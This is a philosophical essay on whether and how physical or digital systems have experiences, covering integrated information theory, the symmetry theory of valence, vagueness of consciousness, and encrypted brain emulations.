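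Lerchner's second argument is about causation. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch even if the voltage symbolized nothing. Lerchner concludes that pain has no effects in a digital simulation. But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner can say that pain in a living body is the same thing as the physical state, and so has effects. A functionalist can say the same of pain and the causal pattern. To rule that out, Lerchner must assume that experience consists in particular physical dynamics, which is what he set out to establish.

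He adds that a graphics processor can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose. That is true, but a simulated calculation does produce a real answer, so the example supports his view only if we already know that pain is more like glucose than like the answer to a calculation.

Lerchner allows that a synthetic system might have experiences if it had the right physical constitution, but he doesn't claim to know what that constitution is. A reader who accepted his whole argument would know that running a program is not enough for suffering, but would still have no way to tell which physical systems suffer.

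### Pleasantness as symmetry

Johnson proposes a physical theory of which experiences are good. It assumes what he calls *qualia formalism*, that for each experience there is a mathematical object that represents it exactly. Every feature of the experience, such as the redness of a tomato or the sharpness of a toothache, would correspond to some feature of that mathematical object.

If so, one feature of the object must correspond to how pleasant the experience is. Johnson proposes that this feature is symmetry, so that a more symmetrical object corresponds to a more pleasant experience (the *symmetry theory of valence*). In mathematics, an object's symmetries are the changes that leave it looking the same. A square has eight (four rotations, counting the one that does nothing, and four reflections), while an oblong has four. To calculate how much happiness or suffering a system contains,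 Johnson multiplies how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is by how intense it is and how conscious the system is.

The symmetry in this theory belongs to the object that represents the whole experience, so the theory does not imply that symmetrical things are pleasant to look at. Johnson still has to explain why people find pure order dull. He suggests that boredom evolved to stop animals from getting stuck in pleasant states, and that it sets in when the brain encounters too little that it failed to predict.

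Nobody can observe the mathematical object directly, so any test has to rely on measurements of the brain. In 2017 Johnson's colleague Andrés Gómez Emilsson presented a method for estimating valence from brain scans. It used *connectome harmonics*, Selen Atasoy's technique for describing brain activity as a mixture of natural wave patterns, somewhat like the tones of a vibrating string. Johnson called the theory's predictions risky and wrote that nobody yet knew whether they were right.

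Even a good correlation in human brains might not show that symmetry is what matters. A commenter on Johnson's 2016 post imagined an artificial agent that learns from rewards, smiles, avoids injuries, protects an injured limb and takes painkillers. A programmer could presumably make its internal states more or less symmetrical without changing any of this behaviour, and swapping rewards for punishments would not reliably change the symmetry. The theory might then imply that an agent is in bliss when it acts as if it were in agony.

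Johnson replied that behaviour and valence can in principle fail to match, but that evolution ties them closely together. He thought an agent that seeks suffering could not evolve without extraordinary effort, and would be orders of magnitude harder to build than an ordinary one. He also thought an agent running on a standard computer probably has only small, fragmentary experiences, because in his view the hardware is what counts. This position is consistent, but it makes behaviour poor evidence in the cases where we would most want the theory's help, such as an unfamiliar machine that appears to be in pain.

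### Where one mind ends

To measure the symmetry of an experience, we must know which matter the experience belongs to. We can calculate any quantity for a brain and a hat together that we can calculate for the brain alone, so Percy's question of where a computation stops also arises for physical properties.

Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, divide this difficulty into three problems. They discuss computational theories, but the problems affect any measure of how conscious a system is. Besides a conscious brain, such a measure may attribute consciousness to parts of that brain (the subsystem problem), to the brain together with attachments that contribute nothing (the embodiment problem), or to a whole group of conscious people (the hive mind problem). If each of the overlapping systems inside one skull had its own headache, treating one person would relieve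 many headaches.

Fekete and colleagues look for a property that a whole system has and its parts lack. Write φ(S) for the value of some property for a system S. In the simplest case, they require that whenever we divide S into a part s and the remainder r,

φ(s) + φ(r) ≠ φ(S),

so that no part contributes its share independently. In addition, S must not itself be such a part of anything larger. They call a property of this kind *systemic*. A conscious brain would then have a definite edge, because adding a hat changes nothing and removing a region does.

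The definition is hard to apply. To find out whether a swarm of bees has a mind of its own, we would have to compare a bee in the swarm with the same bee when the others cannot react to it. Removing the others would not be a fair test, because the bee would also lose its normal surroundings. Fekete and colleagues suggest replacing them with holograms of recorded dances. Similarly, switching off the brain stem would be catastrophic for a person's consciousness, but perhaps only because the brain stem keeps the rest of the brain working.

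Some physicalists look for the boundary of a mind in the electromagnetic field that brain activity produces. This field has no obvious boundary either, because it spreads out and merges with neighbouring fields. Gómez Emilsson and Chris Percy proposed in 2023 that the field's topology could supply one. Topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a surface closes on itself. If part of the field formed a closed pocket, its boundary would be the same in any coordinates, and so frame-invariant in the way Johnson wants. This remains a hypothesis, and its supporters would have to find such pockets in living brains and show that they appear and disappear with consciousness.

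### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* has the most developed rule for getting from physical causes to experience. The rule applies to a set of elements, such as neurons or logic gates, that each have a few possible states and affect one another in a fixed way.

In a simple example, two lights each copy what the other was doing a moment ago. If A is now on and B is off, then A was off and B was on a moment ago. If we cut the connections so that each light goes on or off at random, all four earlier states are equally likely, whatever the present state. The theory measures how much these two sets of probabilities differ. If each light had copied itself instead, cutting the connections between them would have made no difference, and the pair would have had no integrated information.

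For a larger group of elements, we compare every way of dividing the group and keep the division that makes the least difference. We do the same for the group's future states and take the smaller of the two results. Phi (Φ) extends this to the whole system. It measures how much the system's causal structure, including all the smaller groups within it, loses when we cut the connections between two parts in one direction. According to the theory, Φ is the amount of experience.

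Tononi deals with the boundary problems by adding a rule called *exclusion*. As Fekete and colleagues set it out for the 2014 version of the theory, a system S is conscious only if

- Φ(S) is greater than 0;
- every smaller system inside S has a lower Φ;
- no larger system that contains S has a higher Φ.

A person's brain presumably has a higher Φ than a crowd that includes the person, so the crowd has no mind. If surgeons have disconnected the hemispheres of a patient's brain, each hemisphere might have a higher Φ than the two together, and then there would be two minds. The same rule determines the scale at which we describe the system. We calculate Φ for single neurons and for columns of neurons, over milliseconds and over seconds, and keep the description with the highest Φ.

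Shagrir's three-level gate seemed to need this kind of rule. We could calculate Φ for a system of such gates under each grouping of the voltages and keep the grouping with the higher Φ, rather than ask whether medium voltage "really" means 0 or 1. Functionalists can use this method too. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* lists exclusion among the ways to select a grain from a system's own dynamics. Johnson thinks integrated information theory is too functionalist to be correct. He thinks it solves four or five of the eight problems that a formal theory of consciousness must solve, and he expects a more physical version to solve more.

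Integrated information theory differs sharply from liberal functionalism in one respect, because two systems with the same function can differ in Φ. We can unroll a network that contains loops by building a new copy of its parts for each time step and letting each copy pass signals only to the next. For as many steps as we have built, the unrolled network gives the same outputs as the original, but no signal in it travels backwards. Cutting only the backward connections therefore changes nothing, so its Φ is zero, while the original can have a high Φ. Similarly, the Φ of a computer that simulates a brain depends on how the computer's circuits affect one another, and it may be tiny however faithful the simulation is.

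Aaronson objected in 2014 that simple systems can have an enormous Φ. One of his examples was a flat grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours. A large enough grid has a higher Φ than a human brain, although it does nothing anyone would call intelligent. Aaronson took this as a refutation of the theory. Tononi accepted the result and concluded that the grid would be conscious. He pointed out that parts of the cortex are arranged like grids, and that a person staring at a blank wall experiences empty space even though very little seems to be happening.

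Tononi's reply is coherent, and common sense is not a reliable guide to such cases. Johnson makes a similar point in defence of his own theory, quoting the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that common sense about metaphysics contradicts itself. But if we used Φ to decide whose interests count, we might have to put the grid's welfare ahead of a city's, and we would need strong independent evidence for the theory before doing so.

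Fekete and colleagues also doubt that Φ is as independent of the describer as Tononi intends. Before calculating it, someone has to choose how many states each element has and where the thresholds lie. One choice might yield a single mind and another four equal ones, with the same Φ in both cases, and exclusion cannot break a tie. The calculation also treats every logically possible state as equally likely, even those that physical laws rule out.

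Another objection is that the theory assigns Φ to a system in one momentary state. The region with the highest Φ might be at the back of the brain while somebody watches a film and further forward while they discuss it, and the theory does not explain why these would be experiences of one person. Fekete and colleagues think that a proof of stability across states might answer several of these objections. But in 2016 nobody could calculate Φ for more than about twelve two-state elements, so nobody knew how it behaved in anything like a brain.

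### The test in Nature

Researchers cannot in practice calculate Φ for a brain, but the theory's supporters have predicted where in the brain it should be highest. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, used this prediction to test the theory against a rival, *global neuronal workspace theory*. According to the rival theory, people become conscious of something when a burst of activity, called ignition, broadcasts it across the brain. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part in this. Tononi and other supporters of integrated information theory expect consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex.

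Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions, including what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot a few particular targets. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skull in the other 34.

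| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about what a person sees? | Mostly at the back; adding the prefrontal cortex shouldn't help | The prefrontal cortex must carry it too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects; prefrontal cortex mostly lacked information about which way they faced |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the experience | Short prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active for as long as the image; in general, no burst came when it disappeared |
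| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between frontal and early visual areas |

Using recordings from inside the skull, a classifier could tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy from the back of the cortex and about 70 per cent from the prefrontal cortex. But neither side treated the first prediction as critical for Tononi's theory, which concerns the causal power a network has over itself, not how much an outside observer can decode. The missing synchrony was stronger evidence against it, because the theory holds that the connections within a network specify what it experiences.

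*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that neither theory's central prediction held up fully. The consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of the workspace theory have published their interpretation of the data. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have since set out plans to test both theories in mice and non-human primates.

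Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tested each theory's account of the brain and could not directly test its mathematical core. Tononi could accept every result, decide that he had picked the wrong region or the wrong sign of connectivity, and keep the formula for Φ. The test therefore provides only indirect evidence about whether exclusion picks out the right boundaries or whether the grid of gates is conscious.

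### Why reports would match experience

All such experiments depend at some point on what people say about their experiences. Doctors already have a rough measure of awareness called the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 that a machine computes from a patient's brain waves during surgery. A score between 40 and 60 supposedly indicates that the patient is unconscious. But to find out whether a patient was aware during an operation, doctors have to ask them after they wake up, when they are in a different state.

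Johnson's theory makes this dependence more of a problem. He holds that changing the brain's material could change a person's experience without changing the brain's computations. The person would still describe the old experience, because the computations produce the reports. Taylor pointed out that neuroscience could not then test the theory where experience and report diverge. She also asked why we should expect the two to match at all.

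Johnson answered that the brain's exact physical states correspond perfectly to experiences and influence the logical states of the brain's model of itself, and that this self-model produces what the person says. In his account, evolution kept these links reliable because animals benefited from reporting their internal states accurately. He expects blind spots wherever accurate reports brought no advantage.

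The chain explains why reports should carry information about a brain's physical state, but not which aspect of that state is the experience. If pleasantness were some property other than symmetry, the same physical states would cause the same reports, and evolution would have favoured them for the same reasons. The reports can support Johnson's theory only if the first link is true, so he can't use the chain to establish that link.

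The middle link raises a different difficulty because it refers to the *logical* states of the brain's self-model. If Johnson is right about the popcorn, no physical fact determines which logical states a brain is in. He could reply that "logical states" is just a convenient description of what neurons do, and that some such descriptions are much more useful than others. But then his evidence about experience depends on an inexact judgement about what the brain computes, the kind of judgement Taylor was prepared to accept in ethics.

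## The view that inexact judgements are good enough

Taylor could accept that physical states don't map cleanly onto computations because she already accepted inexact judgements in ethics. Nobody has reduced what people value to a short formula. A parent weighing a child's safety against her freedom considers many things at once and could not write down the rule she follows. Taylor thought judgements about which computations a system implements might be equally hard to capture in a rule. She thought accepting this would make her more tolerant of nebulosity in ethics, but not inconsistent.

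Johnson wrote that ethics is ultimately about how to arrange quarks. Taylor replied that painting is, in the same sense, about how to arrange brush strokes, but it is hard to paint well without also thinking about objects. This is a good reason to keep using high-level descriptions such as "pain", but it doesn't remove Johnson's problem. A painted face only has to look like a face to viewers, whereas a dog's pain presumably doesn't depend on how the dog looks to anyone.

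Taylor also listed reasons why people might be uncomfortable without a simple ethical theory. They would find it harder to tell whether they were acting well, and they could never solve ethics once and stop thinking about it. But these reasons are not evidence that a simple theory is true. She still thought simple theories were worth looking for, since even a failed one might show people a new way of seeing ethics.

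Her comparison with human values still allows for a single truth about implementation, even if that truth is as complicated as the numbers in a telephone directory. Later in the exchange she went further and accepted that there might be no fully objective answer. Johnson's charge of contradiction is against this bolder position.

### Nebulosity

David Chapman, who writes the online book *Meaningness*, uses "nebulosity" to mean being like a cloud. In *Clouds and fields*, he points out that a cloud that looks solid from a distance can turn out to be thin fog when we enter it. An evaporating cloud doesn't cease to exist at any exact moment, and we often can't say whether two patches of cloud are one cloud or two. Chapman thinks meanings are vague in the same way, and that this vagueness is a feature of reality rather than a gap in our knowledge, so further investigation would not remove it.

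Clouds are still real, and meteorologists can describe them usefully. Chapman calls the reliable and distinct side of things *pattern*, and Meaningness describes most meanings as both nebulous and patterned to some extent. Chapman names two stances that miss this. As *Meaning lost or muddled by metaphysics* summarises them, eternalism holds that meanings must be perfectly definite, and nihilism holds that they don't exist because they aren't perfectly definite. In these terms, Johnson resembles a nihilist about computations. He infers from the lack of a perfectly definite answer that computations cannot be what matters morally, and Taylor rejects that inference.

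Some nebulosity is a matter of degree, as with whether maroon is a shade of red. In *Clouds and eggplants*, Chapman gives an example that depends on purpose instead. Somebody asks whether there is any water in the fridge and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. Whether that counts as water depends on what the person wants it for, even though nobody is unsure what the fridge contains and the water in the eggplant isn't halfway between water and something else.

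Choosing between rival interpretations of a computer depends on one's purpose, as in the eggplant example, and is less like judging a borderline case such as maroon. An engineer who wants an AND gate can read Shagrir's three-level device as one, and her purpose is enough to justify that reading. But a crab's pain should not depend on what anyone wants the crab for, so this kind of nebulosity is harder to tolerate in ethics than in engineering.

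Chapman makes an exception for mathematics and fundamental physics, where he thinks things can be definitely one way or another. Computations are mathematical objects, so on his view fundamental physical states and computations could both be exact even if the mapping between them was not. This seems to favour Johnson's physical approach. However, Chapman thinks even a stainless steel ball has no exact edge, because we can't definitely say whether some atoms belong to it. Johnson would therefore have to find his property in fundamental physics itself, not in objects like brains.

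### Tables, viruses and pain

Tomasik, writing on Reducing Suffering, applies the same idea to consciousness. If people at a picnic ate their lunch off a flat rock, they could argue about whether the rock is a table, but everyone would recognise this as an argument about words. Tomasik treats the question of whether a digital mind is really conscious in the same way. He thinks of a concept as a cluster of similar things, with clear cases near the centre and doubtful ones further out.

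A critic might say that we can define pain without any such cluster, by attending to a pain we have and using the word "pain" for that feeling. Tomasik replies that pointing works for electrons because all electrons are the same. Minds differ, so someone who points at his own pain still has to decide how similar another creature's state must be to count as pain. This reply works only if different minds share no single inner property that he could be pointing at, and many philosophers think they do share one.

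Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, also compares consciousness with life. Viruses have genes and evolve by natural selection, but they have no cells and cannot reproduce outside a host. The bacteria rickettsia and chlamydia also depend on a host, yet biologists classify them as living. Tomasik thinks requiring living things to have cells is one arbitrary cutoff among several. A similar cutoff could limit consciousness to living things with neurons, which would exclude sponges and all computers. He prefers to attribute some trace of consciousness to everything, though he cares much less about plants and bacteria than about insects.

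Even so, some questions about suffering are still factual. Tomasik compares "consciousness" with "justice". People disagree about what justice is, but once they choose a definition, they can investigate how just a particular society is. Likewise, if we decided that suffering requires a certain kind of self-awareness of painful signals, whether insects have it would be a factual question that biologists could study.

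The comparison with tables is weakest where a mistake could do the most harm, since misclassifying the rock does not harm it. Tomasik replies that a deeper fact would not make the choice for us. If physicists discovered a "pain particle", we would still have to decide whether to care about it. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects physics to supply moral reasons, but Johnson could accept it and still want to know which physical systems are in pain.

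### Whether consciousness has borderline cases

One can also defend vagueness without treating it as a choice of definition. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that some creatures or states are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. He begins with four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He regards the first two as too extreme, and he thinks most of their supporters have to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases anyway. For example, a panpsychist who believes that each electron is conscious must still say which collections of electrons are.

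The main argument against a sharp line is that nearly every scientific theory bases consciousness on something that comes in degrees. Global workspace theory, for example, gives no reason to expect that some exact amount of broadcasting across the brain is enough for consciousness.

Defenders of a sharp line might compare it to the freezing point of water. Many of water's properties change at nearly the same time when it freezes, so if the comparison holds, memory, attention and behaviour should change together when consciousness appears. Schwitzgebel finds no such jump between animal species or in the growth of a fetus, and not every transition into or out of sleep looks like one. If consciousness appears suddenly while everything else changes gradually, then consciousness seems to make hardly any difference to what a creature does.

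The line might instead separate no experience from the faintest possible experience, which Schwitzgebel calls a luminous penny. But it is hard to find an animal with only that much experience. If a lizard is conscious, it presumably sees a fairly detailed scene rather than a single grey dot, and ants and snails have rich senses too. Finding a simple enough mind means considering systems closer to thermostats, and attributing experience to those comes close to panpsychism.

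Schwitzgebel concludes that borderline cases of consciousness probably exist, but he doesn't commit to any particular one. Candidates include garden snails, people waking from an anaesthetic, and people shown an image briefly before a second image masks it. People usually see the first image if it lasts 200 milliseconds and miss it if it lasts 30, so some lengths in between might produce a borderline experience. Schwitzgebel adds in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that an AI system could make information available to only some of its parts, which might make it a borderline case too.

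Many philosophers find this impossible to imagine. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares consciousness to a light, which is on if it shines at all, however dimly. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on The Brains Blog, makes the same point about a patient losing consciousness on a hospital trolley. The patient is only partly awake, but being partly awake definitely feels like something.

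Simon turns this intuition into an argument. He holds that every borderline case of a word has some description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, a man's height can show why he is a borderline case of "tall". Simon thinks a description of a creature's brain and behaviour doesn't show why it is a borderline case of consciousness, because for any such description we can conceive of a zombie, a being that fits the description but has no experience. Describing how the creature's state feels doesn't help either, since a state that feels like something is already conscious.

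Schwitzgebel replies that critics want to know what a borderline state is like before they accept that it exists, which nobody could tell them because there is nothing definite that it is like. He compares them to a pupil who rejects imaginary numbers because she can't count 3*i* sheep. He thinks Simon has at most found a limit in our present concept of consciousness. This reply is convincing if consciousness depends on brain processes in the way most scientists suppose. Schwitzgebel accepts that someone who is certain there are no borderline cases could take his argument as a reason to reject that assumption.

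Michael Tye tries to respect both intuitions. He proposes that all matter has a basic ingredient of consciousness that is never vague, but that it can be vague whether an animal's brain has the arrangement needed for consciousness. Schwitzgebel prefers not to add a new property to nature just to satisfy a demand he considers unreasonable.

Even if Schwitzgebel is right, his argument supports only part of Taylor's case. It explains why we may be unable to say exactly where in the animal kingdom pain begins. But under Johnson's two tables, the same popcorn has quite definite and very different experiences. Simon himself allows that "pain" can be vague, because an experience may fall between a pain and a tickle, but this does not show that an experience could fall between agony and a cat's doze.

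Schwitzgebel contrasts vagueness along a scale with a kind of indeterminacy described by the philosopher David Papineau. Papineau imagines an Inuit word for whale oil and asks whether it applied to a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. It did if the word referred to anything with that appearance and use, but not if it referred to a particular substance. The word's history may not have settled which. Papineau thinks "conscious" may be indeterminate in this way between a type of brain state and a functional pattern. That would be a problem for anyone deciding between physicalism and functionalism, but a functionalist would still have to decide which functional pattern the popcorn has.

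### The charge of contradiction

Johnson claimed that if a physical system has several incompatible interpretations, we can prove both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. We can prove anything from a contradiction, so the computational view of ethics would be worthless.

But the two statements contradict each other only if we leave out the interpretations. A train passenger can be at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track without contradiction. Similarly, A can be better than B under one interpretation and worse under another. To get a contradiction, Johnson has to add that every interpretation gives the system's true value without qualification. Someone who treats all interpretations as equally correct may be committed to this, but Taylor isn't, because she regards some interpretations as much more reasonable than others.

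This answer is incomplete as an ethical view. If we can save only one of A and B, we have to choose even when interpretations disagree about which to save. We therefore need a single ranking, and some way to choose or combine interpretations to get it.

Taylor gave the *universal prior* as an example of a method that is usable without being fully objective. It assigns probabilities to sequences of 0s and 1s before we see any evidence. If a universal computer, which can run any program, takes its program from a series of coin tosses, the prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with that sequence. As with Almond's algorithm detectors, a program of K bits has probability 2^−K, so sequences that a short program can produce are more probable. After nine 0s, we would normally expect another 0, because "print 0 forever" is a short program.

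Which programs are short depends on the reference machine. We could design a computer on which "print nine 0s and then 1s" is one of the shortest programs, and a universal prior based on it would predict a 1 after nine 0s. Taylor pointed out that by changing the machine, one can "prove" that any bit will probably come next. She didn't think this made the universal prior inconsistent. Machines designed this way look strange, although it is hard to say why without appealing to another machine. She thought we could treat interpretations the same way and distrust any reference machine on which popcorn implements a cat.

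A standard result called the *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of machine can matter. Let K_U(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x on universal machine U, and K_V(x) its complexity on universal machine V. Then there is a constant c, which depends on U and V but not on x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This holds because U can run any program, including one that translates V's programs into its own. If we put this translator in front of the shortest program for x on V, the result produces x on U and is longer only by the length of the translator. The same argument works from U to V, and c is the length of the longer translator.

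Suppose again that the genocidal interpretation of the popcorn is a million bits longer than the simplest one. Changing the machine can alter each length by at most c, so it can alter the gap between them by at most 2c. To close the gap, one of the translators would have to be at least half a million bits long. The new machine would practically need the popcorn table built in, so Taylor has good reason to call it strange. But the theorem sets no upper limit on c, and when two interpretations are close in length, even a small c could change which one is shorter.

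### A ranking that reverses

In this example, system A has two interpretations. Under one, A is having a pleasant experience worth +10, and under the other, a painful one worth −100. System B is worth 0 under every interpretation. As in Tomasik's formula, we weight each interpretation by 2^−K and take the average. The two reference machines below differ only in which interpretation of A they make simpler.

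| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the pleasant interpretation | 10 bits | 15 bits |
| Length of the painful interpretation | 15 bits | 10 bits |
| Weights, pleasant to painful | 32 to 1 | 1 to 32 |
| Value of A | (32 × 10 − 1 × 100) / 33 ≈ +6.7 | (1 × 10 − 32 × 100) / 33 ≈ −96.7 |
| Better system | A | B |

The invariance theorem allows this reversal whenever c is at least 5 bits, and a translator between two practical programming languages would normally be far longer than that. A difference of one bit can also change the ranking. A is better than B only if the pleasant interpretation has more than ten times the weight of the painful one, so a lead of four bits (16 to 1) is enough but a lead of three bits (8 to 1) is not.

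Taylor can point out that each machine gives one consistent ranking, so someone who uses only one machine cannot prove both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. Johnson's charge of contradiction therefore fails against anyone who chooses the machine in advance.

Johnson can point out that someone had to choose the machine, and that nothing about A favoured one machine over the other. Both machines might look ordinary, unlike one that counts popcorn as dreaming. Someone who changed machines between decisions could pay to replace B with A, then pay again to switch back. Averaging over many machines doesn't remove the problem, because we would first have to decide how much weight to give each one.

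### What more data can correct

Taylor's comparison leaves out an advantage of the universal prior, which is that an unfortunate choice of reference machine delays the right prediction but doesn't prevent it. Suppose our machine makes "every bit is 0" 20 bits longer than "each bit is a fair coin toss". The coin theory then starts about a million times more probable. If we observe a run of 0s, each 0 has probability 1 under the all-zeros theory and ½ under the coin theory, so it doubles the odds in favour of all zeros. After 20 0s the two theories are level, and after 30 the all-zeros theory is about a thousand times more probable.

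More data about A may not correct its moral weights in this way. If both interpretations fit everything A does and would do, each new observation will fit both equally well. The weights will then stay at 32 to 1 or 1 to 32, and we could not discover by observation that A was worth −96.7.

Data can help us choose between interpretations when they make different predictions. For example, the later behaviour of Tomasik's machine that learns from rewards made sense only if some of the numbers were negative. But such evidence can only correct a mistake about what the system does. If the weights also express how much we care about simple interpretations compared with complicated ones, they are partly a moral choice, like the choice of a definition of justice. If Tomasik adjusted his weights because a result seemed wrong, he would be relying on his own moral judgement rather than an observation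 to correct them.

Someone who believes there is a fact about how A feels can treat each interpretation's weight as the probability that the interpretation is correct. She still needs evidence to set those probabilities. If A behaves identically under both interpretations, its behaviour can't provide that evidence, and she would need a theory of consciousness to judge how likely each one is.

### Faraday or élan vital

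Johnson thought such a theory might exist, and worried that tolerance would discourage people from looking for it. He asked Taylor to imagine the early 1800s, when Michael Faraday was studying electricity and magnetism. People had many rules of thumb about both but no unifying theory. Johnson supposed that some of them must have said there was no pattern to find. There was one, so accepting nebulosity would have been a mistake.

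Johnson also gave the opposite example of élan vital, a special force that some thinkers invoked to explain life. Biologists came to explain growth, reproduction and metabolism by ordinary chemistry, which left no single force to discover. He asked whether consciousness and moral value are like electromagnetism, or whether, like élan vital, they are names for groups of phenomena that don't cluster cleanly. He considered the question open and proposed to settle it by testing whether a theory of consciousness could make new predictions that might turn out false.

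People are poor judges of which concepts are precise. Schwitzgebel observes that someone in 1500 might have thought that gold shades gradually into lead and that a sharp line separates the living from the lifeless. The reverse turned out to be closer to the truth. Our feeling that consciousness must be either on or off could be mistaken in the same way, and so could Tomasik's confidence that consciousness, like life, has no sharp boundary.

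Taylor agreed with most of what Johnson said about Faraday. She thought that conflict between several useful views of the same thing suggests there is more to discover, perhaps a theory that unifies them. She expected theories of consciousness and ethics to keep improving but never to give a complete answer to ethics, and she thought a simple theory was more likely for consciousness than for ethics.

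Her distinction matters for system A. If a law of consciousness correctly predicted people's reports, we might also be able to use it to determine which of A's interpretations, if either, describes an experience, in which case we would no longer need the weights. If consciousness is more like life, there may be no such law, and the question of what A is really feeling may have no better answer than the question of whether a virus is really alive. Biologists can work out how to stop a virus spreading without deciding whether it is alive. It is harder to decide whether to switch A on without knowing what A would feel, because that answer was supposed to guide the decision.

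## Whether a mapping could exist and still be impossible to compute

Suppose physicists found a law that determines what every physical system feels. We might still be unable to use it, because working out what it implies for a particular machine could take longer than the age of the universe. For example, cryptography lets a computer run a program while its memory looks like random numbers to anyone without the key.

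### Computing on scrambled data

Drucker's example uses *fully homomorphic encryption*, in which a computer works on scrambled data and produces a scrambled answer that only the holder of the key can read. The cryptographer Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009.

*Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (Wegloop and Vach, 2020) uses a toy version of Gentry's idea. The key is a secret prime number, say 101. To encrypt a small number, we add any multiple of the key to it. To decrypt, we divide by the key and keep the remainder. So 3 might become 3 + 2 × 101 = 205, and 4 might become 4 + 5 × 101 = 509.

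A computer that has only 205 and 509 can add them to get 714, or multiply them to get 104,345. When we divide these results by the key, 101, the remainders are 7 and 12, which are 3 + 4 and 3 × 4. The computer got both answers right without ever handling a 3 or a 4. This works as long as the answers are smaller than the key. Adding, subtracting and multiplying are enough to run any program, because we can build its logic gates from them. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then "x AND y" is xy and "NOT x" is 1 − x.

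*Privacy-preserving formal concept analysis* (2025) gives the general definition. Let E be encryption and D decryption. For every operation ⊙ on ordinary data, there must be an operation ⊡ on encrypted data such that

D(E(u) ⊡ E(v)) = u ⊙ v for all u and v.

Real schemes also use random numbers, so encrypting the same message twice gives different results. In the toy version, 3 could instead have become 710.

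The toy version is not secure. Every encryption of 0 is a multiple of 101, so anyone who collected a few of them could find the key as their common factor. Secure schemes hide this pattern by adding small random errors. Nobody has proved these schemes unbreakable, but most cryptographers think some would resist even a quantum computer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) say in *Representation biases* that the schemes are too slow for many practical uses, but use them to warn neuroscientists that a system can compute systematically even if its internal states show no readable pattern.

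### A brain whose key is in another galaxy

In Drucker's thought experiment, an encrypted program simulates your brain, and the key is in another galaxy. The machine can be a general-purpose computer that receives the brain program as part of its encrypted data, so watching its operations doesn't reveal what it is simulating. To everyone in our galaxy, it appears only to turn random strings into other random strings. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson asks whether the machine would still be producing your consciousness.

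Aaronson doesn't answer directly, but he explores a condition that might exclude the machine. The condition is that a conscious system must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting records. Those fluctuations would not be encrypted, so they would leak information about what the system was doing. Aaronson says he doesn't know whether the condition is correct, but he considers it because it would solve several puzzles at once.

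### Taylor's argument

Taylor, writing as jessicata, argues that the encrypted brain is probably conscious. She focuses mainly on what a mind believes and leaves aside what colours look like to it.

She writes R for the possible states of reality, P for the possible physical states of the universe and M for the possible mental states of all the minds in it. R may contain more than P, for example if our universe is a simulation running on something else. A function f gives the physical state for each state of reality, and g gives the mental state. She then assumes that each physical state comes with exactly one mental state. It follows that there is a function h from P to M with

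h(f(r)) = g(r) for every possible state of reality r.

This h is a mapping from physics to minds, but its existence doesn't tell us how hard it is to calculate.

Taylor next assumes that a digital computer running a brain emulation can be conscious. She relies partly on Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips. She adds that if we knew no digital computer could be conscious, we would know that we don't live in a computer simulation. She thinks it presumptuous to claim on philosophical grounds that we don't.

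Suppose we encrypt the emulation and keep the key beside the computer. Taylor compares this to a virtual machine, which adds a layer of translation to a program without changing what the program does. She imagines a company that encrypts its emulated workers to get their work without anybody experiencing it. The company could decrypt the results and find papers about consciousness among them. She finds it hard to believe that nobody was conscious while writing them.

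We then move the key a centimetre away, and keep moving it until it is a light-year away. If the mind disappeared at some point, it would do so without any change in what the computer was doing. We could also bring the key back, decrypt everything and find the results of a conscious process that supposedly never took place.

Finally, somebody destroys the distant key. Taylor doubts that this could end the mind, because nothing that happens a light-year away can affect the computer for at least a year. It would also be odd if the mind came back when somebody later guessed the key.

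So the physical state of the universe would determine what the encrypted mind believes, but no feasible computation could recover those beliefs from it. By "feasible" she means polynomial time on the most powerful computer that physics allows, probably a quantum computer. The mind might know the answer to a very hard puzzle, or even its own key, even though someone who knew the position of every particle could not feasibly work out either one.

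### What it costs to refuse a premise

| Premise | What follows if we refuse it |
|---|---|
| Each physical state fixes one mental state | Two physically identical universes could contain different amounts of suffering |
| A digital computer can be conscious | A perfect emulation of a person might have no experiences, whatever it said about them |
| Secure homomorphic encryption is possible | Somebody could break every scheme in feasible time, contrary to what most cryptographers expect |
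| Encryption with the key at hand changes nothing | Some codes for the same program would support a mind and others would not |
| Moving the key changes nothing | A mind would vanish or fade with distance, though the computer did exactly the same things |
| Destroying the key changes nothing | A mind would depend on distant events that had not yet affected it |

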